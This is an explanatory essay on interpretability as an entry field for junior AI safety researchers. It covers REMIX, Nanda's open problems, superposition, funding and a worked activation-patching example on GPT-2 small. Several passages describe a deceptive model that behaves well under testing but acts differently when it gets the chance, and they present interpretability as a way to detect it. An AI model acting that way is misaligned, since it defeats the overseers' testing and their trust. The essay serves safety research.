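# Interpretability as an entry point for junior AI safety researchers

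## What is interpretability, and what does it mean for a field to absorb junior researchers?

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. It is one of the main branches of AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It has a reputation for being easy to enter, because a newcomer can download a small model, run experiments on one ordinary graphics processor (GPU) and have results within weeks. Critics say that this ease drew more people to interpretability than its value for safety warranted. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, judged the proportion of junior researchers working on it "too high", and a short forum essay, *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, called the effort "highly disproportionate to how promising it is". Richard Ngo strongly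 disagreed with Segerie about the value of the work, but granted in his reply that, on Segerie's numbers, people were "probably overweighting it".

### Inside a language model

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its developers write the training procedure, which finds the numbers, called weights, that make those operations useful. The weights stay fixed once training ends. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used in a good deal of interpretability research, has about 124 million of them. Activations are the intermediate results the network computes between input and output, so they change with every input. Anyone who has a model's weights can record each activation and overwrite it to see how the rest of the computation changes. Someone who can only use a model through a chat window can't see or change its activations, which is why so much of the research uses models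 with downloadable weights.

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 small). This list passes through a stack of layers (twelve in GPT-2 small), each of which adds to the numbers in it. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Most layers in models of this kind have a block of neurons that works on each position separately and a set of attention heads that carry information from one position to another.

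Attention heads come up constantly in this literature, and an example helps. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", so information about the earlier names has to reach the end of the sentence somehow. A head moves it in a few steps. From the list at each position it computes three shorter lists, a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, by multiplying the list by weights. It then scores the query at position *i* against the key at every position *j* up to and including *i*:

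s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

Here *d* is the length of the shorter lists, 64 in GPT-2 small. The head turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one,

a(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σₘ exp s(i, m)

and adds up the values in those proportions, Σⱼ a(i, j) v(j). After one more multiplication by weights, the result goes into the list at position *i*. If a head at the end of the sentence gives most of its share to "Mary", it has in effect copied information about Mary to the place where the model needs it. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and nothing in the weights labels what any of them is for.

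### What mechanistic interpretability tries to find

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of interpretability that tries to identify the specific internal computations behind a behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review with 29 authors, distinguishes it from two older lines of work. One builds models simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees. The other explains single decisions, for instance by marking the pixels that most influenced an image classifier. Mechanistic researchers study how a network solves a whole class of problems. Under the review's demanding standard, they understand a network's decision-making when they can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

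In practice, much of this is reverse engineering. Researchers divide the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal, often by activation patching (copying an internal value from one run of the model into another). They hope to find a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The sentence about Mary and John is the standard example because a team led by Kevin Wang traced a circuit for it in GPT-2 small in 2022. Segerie points out that this circuit explains why the model ranks "Mary" above "John" but not why either name is a candidate in the first place.

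Networks sometimes compute answers in ways that no person would have guessed. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network used a Fourier transform, representing numbers as waves and combining them, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect.

Dividing a network into parts is also difficult. Many individual neurons and attention heads, the most obvious units, respond to several unrelated things, so a simple description of one neuron is often wrong. Researchers have therefore turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Others instead start from a human concept and search the network for whatever corresponds to it.

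### The main hope for safety

A model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of image classifiers that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. AI safety researchers worry about a model that behaves well during testing because good behaviour gets it through the test, but would act differently once it had the chance. Testing outputs cannot distinguish this model from a trustworthy one, because both produce the same outputs during testing, but inspecting the internals might. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) described this idea as he understood it from Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Developers would examine what a model had learned before releasing it, and if they found something dangerous, they would discard it and train again. Olah's team rehearsed this with an "auditing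 game". One researcher altered a network, perhaps so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and a second researcher had to find the alteration from the internals, without looking at the network's mistakes. Hubinger added the condition that the model must not be actively trying to deceive the tools, which excludes the hardest version of the problem. Segerie regards detecting deception as the main motivation for interpretability research generally, but thinks it is out of reach.

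### Absorptive capacity

Economists who study foreign aid use the term absorptive capacity for a country's ability to use additional money effectively. In *Measuring absorptive capacity constraints to foreign aid*, Feeny and de Silva (2012) note that many empirical studies find diminishing returns to aid. A research field can also see diminishing returns as it adds people. Its absorptive capacity is the number of additional people it can put to productive work with a given amount of money and supervision per person. The definition fixes the amount per person because any field can take in more people if it gives each of them less help.

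At least five inputs go into it: money for stipends and salaries, compute (the processor time and memory that experiments need), the time of mentors, a supply of questions that a beginner can start on, and jobs for people afterwards. To a first approximation the scarcest input sets the limit. Let a program have a budget *B* and a cost *c* per person, *H* mentor hours a week of which each person needs *h*, compute for *G* people and *Q* suitable questions, one for each person. Its intake *N* can then be no larger than

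N = min(B/c, H/h, G, Q)

If a hypothetical program has enough money for 100 people, compute for 500 and research questions for 200, but its mentors can supervise only 40, it can take 40. Doubling the budget doesn't raise that number unless some of the money can buy more mentor time. The formula is too rigid, because a good tutorial or a published list of open problems saves some mentor hours, and a junior researcher who stays in the field may become a mentor a few years later.

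Mentor time seems to be the scarce resource at present, at least according to people who hire. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a training program described below, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety. It reported that even where funding exists, each senior researcher can supervise only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers. The report synthesised impressions of AI safety as a whole, so it gives no figure for interpretability.

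The formula omits jobs because they work differently from the other inputs. The number of jobs may not limit how many people start a course, but it does limit how many are still doing research a year or two later. The shortage of supervisors also affects hiring. The organisations that MATS Research interviewed tended to hire people who needed little supervision, which excludes many of the juniors who come out of courses. Interpretability could therefore have cheap experiments and plenty of open questions but still have room for few additional people, if each of them needed as much of a mentor's time as in any other branch of AI safety.

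### The organisations involved

AI laboratories such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build the most capable models, run interpretability teams, and provide both mentors and jobs. Grantmakers pay for much of the work outside the laboratories. Open Philanthropy, funded chiefly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, has supported AI safety since 2015 and was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). One of its teams funds capacity building, which is work justified by the skills and people it produces rather than by research results. The team gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by one of its members. The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, many of them to individuals. Marius Hobbhahn used one to do safety research alongside his doctorate in 2022, and later founded Apollo Research,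 a safety organisation with an interest in interpretability.

Training programs connect newcomers to the rest of the field. MATS, formerly SERI MATS, is a fellowship that pairs junior researchers with mentors, and Coefficient Giving is among its funders. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast episode with one of MATS's directors, put the number of alumni at about 446; MATS sponsors the podcast. ARENA is a course in the engineering skills that AI safety research requires, and it ends with a project. A former organiser, replying to Segerie, said that the primary purpose of these projects is to give participants engineering practice and experience of working in a group, not to produce researchers or impressive results.

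### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who recommend interpretability to newcomers often conflate three claims: that the field is easy to enter, that junior researchers produce sound results, and that those results reduce the risk from AI. Each can be true while the next is false. A student might get an experiment running in a weekend but misread the results. Another might correctly explain how GPT-2 small completes a sentence about Mary and John, but the explanation might not help anyone detect a deceptive model.

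How easy the field is to enter depends mostly on how long a newcomer takes to run a first real experiment, how much the compute costs, and how many hours a mentor spends on each person. Enrolment figures are weaker evidence because they measure interest in the work and are a poor guide to how much supervision people need. A project that is easy for a student to start may also be hard for the field to support, since even one that needs almost no compute can take up a good part of a senior researcher's week.

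Judging whether research is sound requires evidence about the results themselves, such as whether other researchers reproduced the finding and whether the proposed mechanism predicts what the model does on inputs that nobody used in developing it. Causal scrubbing is one quantitative test. Researchers replace the activations that their explanation treats as interchangeable and measure how much of the model's performance remains. Segerie cites a team that revised its explanation of a two-layer model four times and recovered 86 per cent of performance on this measure, but still had no fully specific or human-readable account. Publication alone is weaker evidence here than in most sciences because young AI safety researchers can train, find funding and publish their own work without going through a journal, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes. A fair assessment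 would also include the projects that went nowhere and account for how much of a good paper came from the mentor.

Evidence that the results reduce risk is the hardest to get. The most persuasive evidence would be an audit of a model similar to those companies deploy, in which interpretability tools exposed a dangerous flaw that ordinary testing had missed and the company changed its plans in response. The comparison with ordinary testing is essential because Segerie's central objection is that anything one wants to do with interpretability can probably be done better without it. Any benefit also has to be weighed against the harm interpretability could do, since better knowledge of how networks work may help companies build more powerful ones. Hubinger reports that Olah accepted this and was betting that the benefits would outweigh it.

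How easy a field is to enter does not settle whether its work is valuable. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) argues that selection effects favour people who do easy things, whether or not those are the right things to do. He adds that, on this model, the easy things may well be the right ones.

A project with a worthless result can still build capacity, because the person it trains may do valuable work later. Segerie accepts that interpretability is very good at recruiting technical people, but thinks that most of them should then move on to something else. Career histories are the natural evidence of such benefits, though they are hard to interpret. In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, 60 per cent named a program or organisation funded by its capacity-building team among the four main influences on their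 careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* warns that some respondents came to the survey through such organisations, and that the funder itself asked the questions.

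## Who argued that interpretability suits junior researchers, and on what grounds?

The case for interpretability as a field for newcomers was first aimed at established researchers. In 2019, Olah wanted machine learning researchers, neuroscientists and biologists to switch to it. By the end of 2022, advocates were inviting almost anyone who could program and knew some linear algebra. They often argued that experiments required few resources and that there were plenty of unanswered questions to work on. Most argued separately that interpretability mattered for safety.

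### Olah's pitch to established scientists

Hubinger reported Olah's reasons in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. One was that few laboratories could train the largest models, and interpretability offered researchers without much compute a way to stay relevant. Olah also thought the field had so many easy results left that impressive findings should come fairly readily over the next few years. And he expected the work to appeal to people who care about traditional scientific virtues, which he thought machine learning neglected in pursuit of higher benchmark scores.

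Olah had in mind outsiders from neuroscience, who trace connections and pathways in animal brains, and from systems biology, who do something similar with proteins. He thought their standards of evidence and intuitions about circuits might be as useful in interpretability as expertise in machine learning. He believed those who switched would be able to get funding, run experiments much more easily, and find publishable results that nobody had found yet.

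A neuroscientist who took up the offer would be as new to AI safety as an undergraduate, but she would already know how to design a controlled experiment and how to distrust a result she liked. An undergraduate might know neither, so Olah's argument doesn't apply to students without some further reason to think they can learn those habits quickly.

Olah also saw that cheap experiments weren't enough to build a field. Universities hired and promoted machine learning researchers largely for conference papers that set benchmark records, which careful descriptions of what a network has learned don't do. He founded a journal, Distill, to publish such descriptions in a form that other academics would take seriously and cite. He was trying to increase the field's absorptive capacity by making it easier for people who did this work to get jobs.

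Hubinger also listed four safety benefits of interpretability, in Olah's order of importance. The first was auditing models before release. The second was deliberate design, in which engineers would use their understanding of why models work to improve them, instead of relying on trial and error. Olah expected this to change attitudes too. Someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one, but once they have seen a proper structural analysis, they will notice when one is missing. The third benefit was feedback during training on how a model reached its answer, much as teachers ask pupils to show their work. The danger is that the model learns only to look right. The fourth was "microscope AI", in which people train a model to predict data, study what it has learned and act on that knowledge themselves. Olah doubted that microscopes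 could compete with AI systems that act on their own, and placed most of his hope in the other three benefits.

Nothing in this ranking depends on the work being cheap or easy to start. Recruitment still mattered, because deliberate design and microscopes both required the machine learning field to change so that a large share of researchers would catalogue what existing models do. Olah believed that people could translate a whole network into readable code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, if they were willing to inspect every neuron. Such a project could use many people, so recruiting them was partly a means to the safety benefits, but whether beginners could do the work is a separate question.

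Olah also found that stronger vision models tended to have clearer concepts inside them than weaker ones, and he expected the trend to continue until models reached about human level. If he was right, the small models that a newcomer can afford may be harder to interpret than the large ones that people most need to understand, which would be a drawback of low-budget research.

### REMIX, an attempt to do it at scale

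In October 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tried to get a large group of newcomers working on mechanistic interpretability at the same time. Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* that they expected to accept 30 to 50 people for at least a month each, mostly in December and January. Redwood would cover travel and housing and pay participants for their time. Applicants needed to know basic Python, a standard numerical library and linear algebra, but they didn't need experience of interpretability. Those who had never studied transformers, a type of neural network, would first build one from preparatory materials. The organisers were most interested in people who had done empirical science in any field, such as economics, biology or physics.

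Participants would spend the first week in training. On Monday they would learn to break down a network's computation with Redwood's software, and by Friday be reproducing parts of the study of Mary and John in GPT-2 small. Small groups would then each try to explain how a model, probably GPT-2 small again, performs some behaviour. A few people would come early and stay for about two months as team leaders, helping the others get started and advising them.

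Nadeau and colleagues thought interpretability suited junior researchers because experiments on a network are easy to control. A researcher can rerun a model with only one feature of the input changed, extract almost any internal quantity, and run many inputs at once to see average behaviour. They also thought a junior researcher might plausibly discover something important, because hardly anyone had worked on the big questions, such as how similar different models are inside.

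None of that was new in 2022, but Redwood believed it now had a way to check the work. Its researchers had seen the lack of a clear standard of evidence as a major obstacle to spreading interpretability across many people, and had expected such research to be pretty unreliable. Causal scrubbing gave them a standard. It tests an explanation by swapping activations that the explanation treats as interchangeable, and it derives a large set of these swaps from the explanation automatically. Nadeau and colleagues acknowledged that it could only reject hypotheses, since a mistaken explanation can survive the swaps, but thought it would still make everyone's research far quicker to review. Participants could explore however they liked, as long as they applied causal scrubbing to any serious research they submitted for internal review.

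Redwood was trying to lower *h*, the hours of mentor time each person needs in the formula for a program's intake. A dozen groups can work in parallel only if someone can tell, without redoing each project, which groups wrongly believe their results.

The organisers acknowledged that running an experiment is easier than understanding it. When Redwood's researchers removed the influence of the circuit they had found in the Mary and John study, GPT-2 small still did the task surprisingly well. Other attention heads had changed their behaviour in ways that compensated for the loss, and the researchers could not explain why or how. A beginner who stopped after that first experiment might have concluded that the circuit hardly mattered.

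### Why Redwood thought it was worth doing

Besides research results, Redwood hoped to find people to hire, train others for work elsewhere, and get practice at running large collaborations. Buck Shlegeris, one of its leaders, estimated that the research alone would justify the money spent and probably the organisers' time. But he saw strong reasons to distrust this estimate, because large groups rarely make progress by working together in this way. He wrote that the decision therefore rested to some extent on "more boring, capacity-building considerations", which included the value of the people the project would train.

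Shlegeris's main concern was that researchers had picked behaviours they expected to be easy to explain. He called the resulting work "streetlight interpretability", after the fallacy of searching only where it is easiest to look. He suspected that simple algorithms like the one behind the Mary and John sentence were the exception, and that models mostly rely on huge numbers of correlations and rules of thumb. When Redwood made an early attempt to explain how a model chooses between "is" and "was", it found many small effects but no simple mechanism.

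Shlegeris still thought that streetlight interpretability looked pretty good, and he had found each new example useful so far. But he could easily believe that the benefits would tail off after ten or so more projects. REMIX was planned for 30 to 50 participants. In groups of four, with one project per group, they would have produced between 7 and 12 projects. By Shlegeris's guess, the benefits would therefore begin to decline after about one cohort, however many people were able to do the research.

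### What became of REMIX

REMIX first ran in the winter of 2022–23, according to Redwood Research. The organisers aimed for 30 to 50 participants, which is only a rough guide to how many took part.

Redwood's leaders lost faith in the research at about the same time. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on interpretability at Redwood, recalled that they were already much more pessimistic before REMIX began. Shlegeris said on the same podcast that during a week's break in the program, in about December 2022, he walked around the empty classroom wondering whether mechanistic interpretability made sense, and grew more sceptical.

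Causal scrubbing, which had made REMIX look feasible, was part of the reason. When Redwood applied it to explanations that people had given over the years, the scores were unimpressive. Greenblatt meanwhile kept studying "is" and "was" in models with two to four layers, and found a great many heuristics with no simple way to write them down. The two men also tried to list the safety problems that nobody could solve without understanding a model's internals. Specific problems very often had an easier solution that did not involve the kind of detailed explanation REMIX participants were producing.

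Shlegeris and Greenblatt both now think Redwood would have done better not to do interpretability at all. Their judgement is probably stronger in hindsight, and it is partly about Redwood in particular. Shlegeris says Redwood was good at working out what to do when time and resources are short, and ambitious interpretability gave it little chance to use that strength. Greenblatt described Neel Nanda's approach as productive and reasonable, summarising it as choosing some good projects and getting MATS fellows to do them. So neither man's regret is an argument against giving junior researchers bounded interpretability projects.

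Shlegeris and Greenblatt single out three results from Redwood's interpretability years: the Mary and John circuit, causal scrubbing and the work on "is" and "was". Redwood had begun all three before REMIX opened. REMIX's effect on participants' careers is harder to judge. Its training week followed the format of an earlier Redwood bootcamp in general machine learning, first held in December 2021 with about 40 people. Shlegeris thinks that many, maybe most, of the bootcamp's attendees now work on AI safety, but grants that a lot of them would have done so anyway. Because the bootcamp taught machine learning in general, its record is only weak evidence about whether interpretability is an especially good subject to train people on.

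### Nanda's open list of questions

Redwood brought people to Berkeley and directed their work. Bringing in beginners takes fewer resources if the questions are published and anyone can choose one. Nanda took this approach in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts that began in 2022. He opened with a guide to getting started and then grouped the problems by theme. The themes included tiny language models, networks trained on simple algorithms, the search for circuits in real language models, and how a model's internals develop during training.

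Nanda promoted the list widely. In a talk, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, he told an audience only loosely familiar with the subject that he was there partly to advertise the list. One reader put the problems into a spreadsheet, *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*, to help people scan them quickly, find collaborators and avoid duplicating each other's work. Alignment Jam (2023), which runs weekend research competitions, had Nanda as a speaker that January and pointed entrants to his list for ideas for their 48-hour projects.

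A list like this adds to *Q*, the supply of questions that a beginner can start on, and once it is written, the field can keep using it with almost no effort. It is much less help to a beginner who wants to know whether an answer is right. REMIX participants had a common test and an internal review for that, while people working through Nanda's problems alone had to critique their own work or find a mentor.

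By 2025 Nanda was telling newcomers that mechanistic interpretability is unusually easy to learn on one's own, because there is plenty of teaching material, the work needs little compute and results come back quickly. He advised them to spend at most a month on the basics before trying projects of a few days each. He was equally insistent that the more exciting a result is, the more likely it is to be false, that learning to generate good research ideas takes a long time, and that a good mentor makes everything much easier. He had also become pessimistic about fully reverse engineering networks, the ambition that Olah described in 2019, and preferred work with more immediate practical aims. He still recommended the field to newcomers, and the features that make it easy to enter do not depend on full reverse engineering being achievable.

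### A cheap question that might also be an important one

Shlegeris worried that researchers were choosing questions because they were easy. In early 2023 Olah, who had by then moved to Anthropic, argued in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023) that superposition was among the most important questions. Superposition is a way for a network to represent more features than it has neurons, by spreading each feature across several neurons that also serve other features. Olah told an audience he expected to include sceptics that the value of interpretability research for safety would "rise or fall" on superposition. He also recommended the problem for its rich mathematics and because it was "very amenable to research without access to lots of compute".

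A small example shows why so little compute is enough. Suppose that a network has only two numbers in which to store five features. It can give each feature *i* its own direction **w**(i) in the plane, a vector of length one, with the five directions spaced 72 degrees apart. If *f(i)* is the strength of feature *i*, the network stores

**x** = Σᵢ f(i) **w**(i)

and can read feature *i* back out with a dot product,

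**x** · **w**(i) = f(i) + Σⱼ f(j) cos θ(i, j),  summing over every j other than i,

where θ(i, j) is the angle between two directions. The sum on the right is interference from the other features. When only one feature is active, with strength 1, the two nearest directions wrongly read about 0.31 and the other two about −0.81. The network can remove these errors by treating every reading below some threshold as zero. When several features are active at once, the errors combine with the true readings and a threshold can't separate them. The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time.

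Olah reported that toy networks store only as many features as they have dimensions when the features are always active. As the features become sparser, the networks store more of them, eventually reaching five in two dimensions. A network this small trains in minutes on a laptop.

Olah worried that until researchers understand superposition, it may always hide behaviours in a model that could suddenly appear. He recommended the problem first for its importance to safety and second because it takes few resources to study, which answers the streetlight objection better than most replies do. But the experiments that take few resources are not the important ones. Olah said that superposition is hard to study directly in real models, and that the evidence for it in large ones was only suggestive.

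Anthropic later used sparse autoencoders to find over 30 million features in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Amodei suspects that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Outsiders could not have searched Claude 3 Sonnet this way, because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nevertheless invited outsiders into the field in the same 2025 essay. He called interpretability a natural fit for academic and independent researchers because it resembles basic science and "many parts of it can be studied without needing huge computational resources". Like Olah six years earlier, he singled out neuroscientists, who he said would find it much easier to collect data from artificial networks than from brains. He was speaking mainly to trained scientists, and he had a stake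 in recruiting them, since he ended the invitation by mentioning open positions on Anthropic's interpretability team.

Amodei gave a different argument for interpretability's safety value. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI that would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power before a company releases a model, and he said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching that point within five to ten years. But he feared there might be less time, because extremely powerful systems could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. This complicates the invitation to beginners, because although a neuroscientist might be useful within months, a student who needs two years of training could finish after the period that worried Amodei most.

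### What Open Philanthropy put in writing

All of these people were trying to attract researchers, so they were likely to mention whatever made the work attractive. A funder's stated reasons are better evidence of whether ease of entry also attracted money. In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for deep learning research that could help with AI alignment, the problem of building powerful AI systems that reliably try to do what their designers intended. It presented the call as part of its work on reducing the risks from advanced AI. Anyone could apply, including independent researchers, for up to $1 million over up to two years.

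Olah wrote the interpretability section of the call. Bergal and Beckstead, who were running the call, posted it as *Interpretability* (2021). Olah's main argument was about safety. Testing can catch problems people anticipate, he wrote, but it helps less with deceptive models or problems nobody thought to test for. Software engineers catch unexpected faults by reading and reasoning about code, and reverse engineering might allow the same with neural networks. As early evidence, he cited an analysis of CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text. Researchers had found neurons in CLIP related to religion, mental health, disability and pregnancy, whereas work on bias in machine learning had mostly concentrated on a few categories such as race and gender.

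Further down, where Olah suggested specific research directions, he recommended finding new features and circuits "especially as a starter project", because the research risk was comparatively low. A person could reliably find an interesting feature, work out the circuit behind it and have a fairly interesting result, which made this "a pretty natural entry point". He thought the practice would also protect people from a common failure in interpretability, describing things that don't correspond to anything in the model. He added that each new circuit would bring researchers closer to a complete account of one network. They had by then explained about 30 per cent of the neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah admitted that this last argument depended heavily on the assumption that people can understand every feature. He also conceded that the largest circuit anyone had reverse engineered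 had only about 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude fewer than a modern language model. He did not give low compute as a reason.

These remarks told applicants where they might begin, but none of the criteria for proposals favoured a project for being easy to start. Olah asked for methods that work on standard networks, can uncover algorithms nobody expected, and could in principle scale to a complete understanding of a model given enough human effort. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had not worked on interpretability, commented under the post that he was very excited about work on small parts of models, even by people who didn't worry much about scaling it up. His reasons were also about safety. He said that such research might provide compelling warnings of future risks, and that many of the concrete plans for aligning AI relied on it.

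Open Philanthropy's written case for interpretability in 2021 rested almost entirely on safety. It mentioned ease of entry only as advice to applicants, in words supplied by the field's best-known advocate. One call for proposals is too little evidence to infer what other grantmakers thought, or what Open Philanthropy thought in later years.

Open Philanthropy's interpretability grants went to universities, and it named five recipients: David Bau at Northeastern, Eugene Belilovsky at Concordia, Ruth Fong at Princeton, Surya Ganguli at Stanford and Roger Grosse at Toronto. One version of its page *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists a total of $15.7 million for all the research directions in the call, and another lists $14.5 million. Academics often spend research grants on doctoral students, so some of this money may have reached junior researchers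 through supervisors who could train them.

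## What does a first project involve, and how much compute does it need?

Some interpretability projects need little compute and others need a lot, although nearly everyone who recommended the field to newcomers said that the experiments need little. The study of how GPT-2 small handles sentences about Mary and John is a good example to work through, because Redwood chose it for REMIX's training week and researchers still use the same task to try out new methods.

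### Choosing a behaviour and a way to score it

For *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues wanted to study a model behaviour that occurs in natural English but could follow a simple rule. A model can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice and outputting the other. The researchers wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Every name was a single token, so the model had to predict only one token to give its answer.

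The next step is to put a number on how well the model does. Just before GPT-2 small produces probabilities, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token it knows. The logit difference is the gap between the two names:

LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

Each unit of LD multiplies the odds in favour of Mary by about 2.7, so an LD of 3 makes Mary about 20 times as likely as John. Wang and colleagues measured an average LD of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, with the right name ahead of the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a recent project on the same model and task, reports an accuracy of only 79.7 per cent. The most likely reason is that it is harder for the right name to score higher than every other word in the vocabulary than to score higher than one other name. A beginner has to choose how to measure success before looking at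 any activations.

Most researchers prefer the logit difference for this task because anything in the model that makes both names more likely cancels out, leaving only what favors one name over the other. Probabilities are also harder to interpret. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that patching effects mostly add up in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere.

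### Patching one head at a time

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one detail. The clean prompt is the sentence above. The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so that it ends "Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer becomes "John". The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, runs it on the corrupted prompt and records LD, and then runs the corrupted prompt again with one head's output overwritten by the saved value. The score for that head is

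(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose LD is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −3.0 on the corrupted one, and patching one head raises LD on the corrupted prompt to 1.5. The score is 4.5 / 6.0, or 0.75, so copying the head's output recovers three quarters of the LD lost to the corruption.

Scores usually fall between 0 and 1, but they can fall outside that range. If LD is lower on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one, the denominator is negative, and a patch that makes the model more wrong raises the score. This bug is easy to miss because the code runs without errors. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies the task in a different type of language model, fixes it by using the absolute value of the denominator.

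A full sweep repeats the patched run for each of the 144 heads and averages the results over many sentences. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) did this with 500 prompts and flagged each head whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Every flagged head belonged to the circuit that Wang's team had found. But the sweep found only one of the three heads that copy the answer to the end of the sentence, and they concluded that finding the whole circuit takes more targeted patching and a lot of manual inspection.

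Zhang and Nanda also tried another common way of corrupting a prompt, adding random noise to the model's representation of the key word. With noise, one head in the first layer appeared to make the model worse at the task, although the original study had evidence that it helps. They suspect that the noise pushes the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, which breaks the mechanism under study. They recommend swapping words instead.

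The direction of the patch also determines what the experiment tests. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If two heads do the same job, each may be sufficient even though neither is necessary, so a beginner who patches in only one direction can easily claim too much.

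### The circuit, and the heads that filled in for it

Wang's team used path patching rather than relying on the plain sweep. Path patching changes only what one head sends directly to a chosen destination. The team first looked for the heads that fed the model's output directly, then for the heads that fed those, and worked back towards the input.

Their circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, three of which explain most of how it works. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and record that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject of the sentence) carry this information to the final word, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Name mover heads then give most of their attention to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The team tested the copying separately by simulating what each name mover would write if it attended fully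 to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

To see whether they had missed any copies, Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages taken over sentences about unrelated people. LD fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. The team picked out the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. Four of the eight had closely resembled name movers before the removal, while the other four had behaved differently. The team guessed that the backup heads took over because of dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network so that it learns to work without any one of them.

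Backup heads make it hard to tell when a circuit is complete. The circuit reached 87 per cent of the full model's LD when the team replaced every other head with an average. A simpler circuit without the backup heads did even better on this test. It failed only when the team removed parts from both the circuit and the model and compared the results. When the team searched for the most damaging removals, their own circuit failed too. The LD gap between the circuit and the model reached 3.09, compared with the full model's original LD of 3.56.

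The explanation did lead to one useful prediction. If the model identifies the subject by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. When the team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Repeating "John" did not have this effect. The team acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, which is an example of Segerie's objection.

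A newcomer who repeats this study today will practise a technique but won't discover much. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5, when asked about the circuit, described the name movers and S-inhibition heads from memory and listed individual heads, though it credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood. The study is a good exercise because students can check their results against a published answer, but they can also get through it with an AI assistant without understanding much.

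### What the sweep costs

A person can estimate the compute on the back of an envelope. For each token, a language model uses roughly every weight once, in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about 2 × (number of weights) operations per token. With 124 million weights, a 15-token sentence costs about 3.7 × 10⁹ operations, and 1,000 sentences cost 3.7 × 10¹². The sweep repeats that for each of the 144 heads:

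2 × (1.24 × 10⁸) × 15 × 1,000 × 144 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁴ operations

An ordinary GPU that sustains 10¹³ operations a second finishes the experiment in about a minute. Real code wastes some of the hardware's speed, but even if this estimate is ten times too low, it takes about ten minutes.

The same calculation for a model with 70 billion weights and 5,120 heads gives about 10¹⁹ operations. That is about 20,000 times as many, because the model is about 565 times larger and has 36 times as many heads to patch. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, a fair assumption for a data-centre GPU, the sweep takes about 30 hours.

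Memory is a more immediate obstacle than time. GPT-2 small occupies half a gigabyte. The larger model, at two bytes per weight, needs 140 gigabytes just to store its weights, and a good consumer graphics card has 24. The student would have to rent several data-centre GPUs and learn the separate skill of splitting a model across them.

Heads are also fairly coarse parts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (*AtP*, 2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each one would take its own forward pass, and running them all on the same data-centre GPU would take more than a century.

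### Replacing the sweep with a gradient

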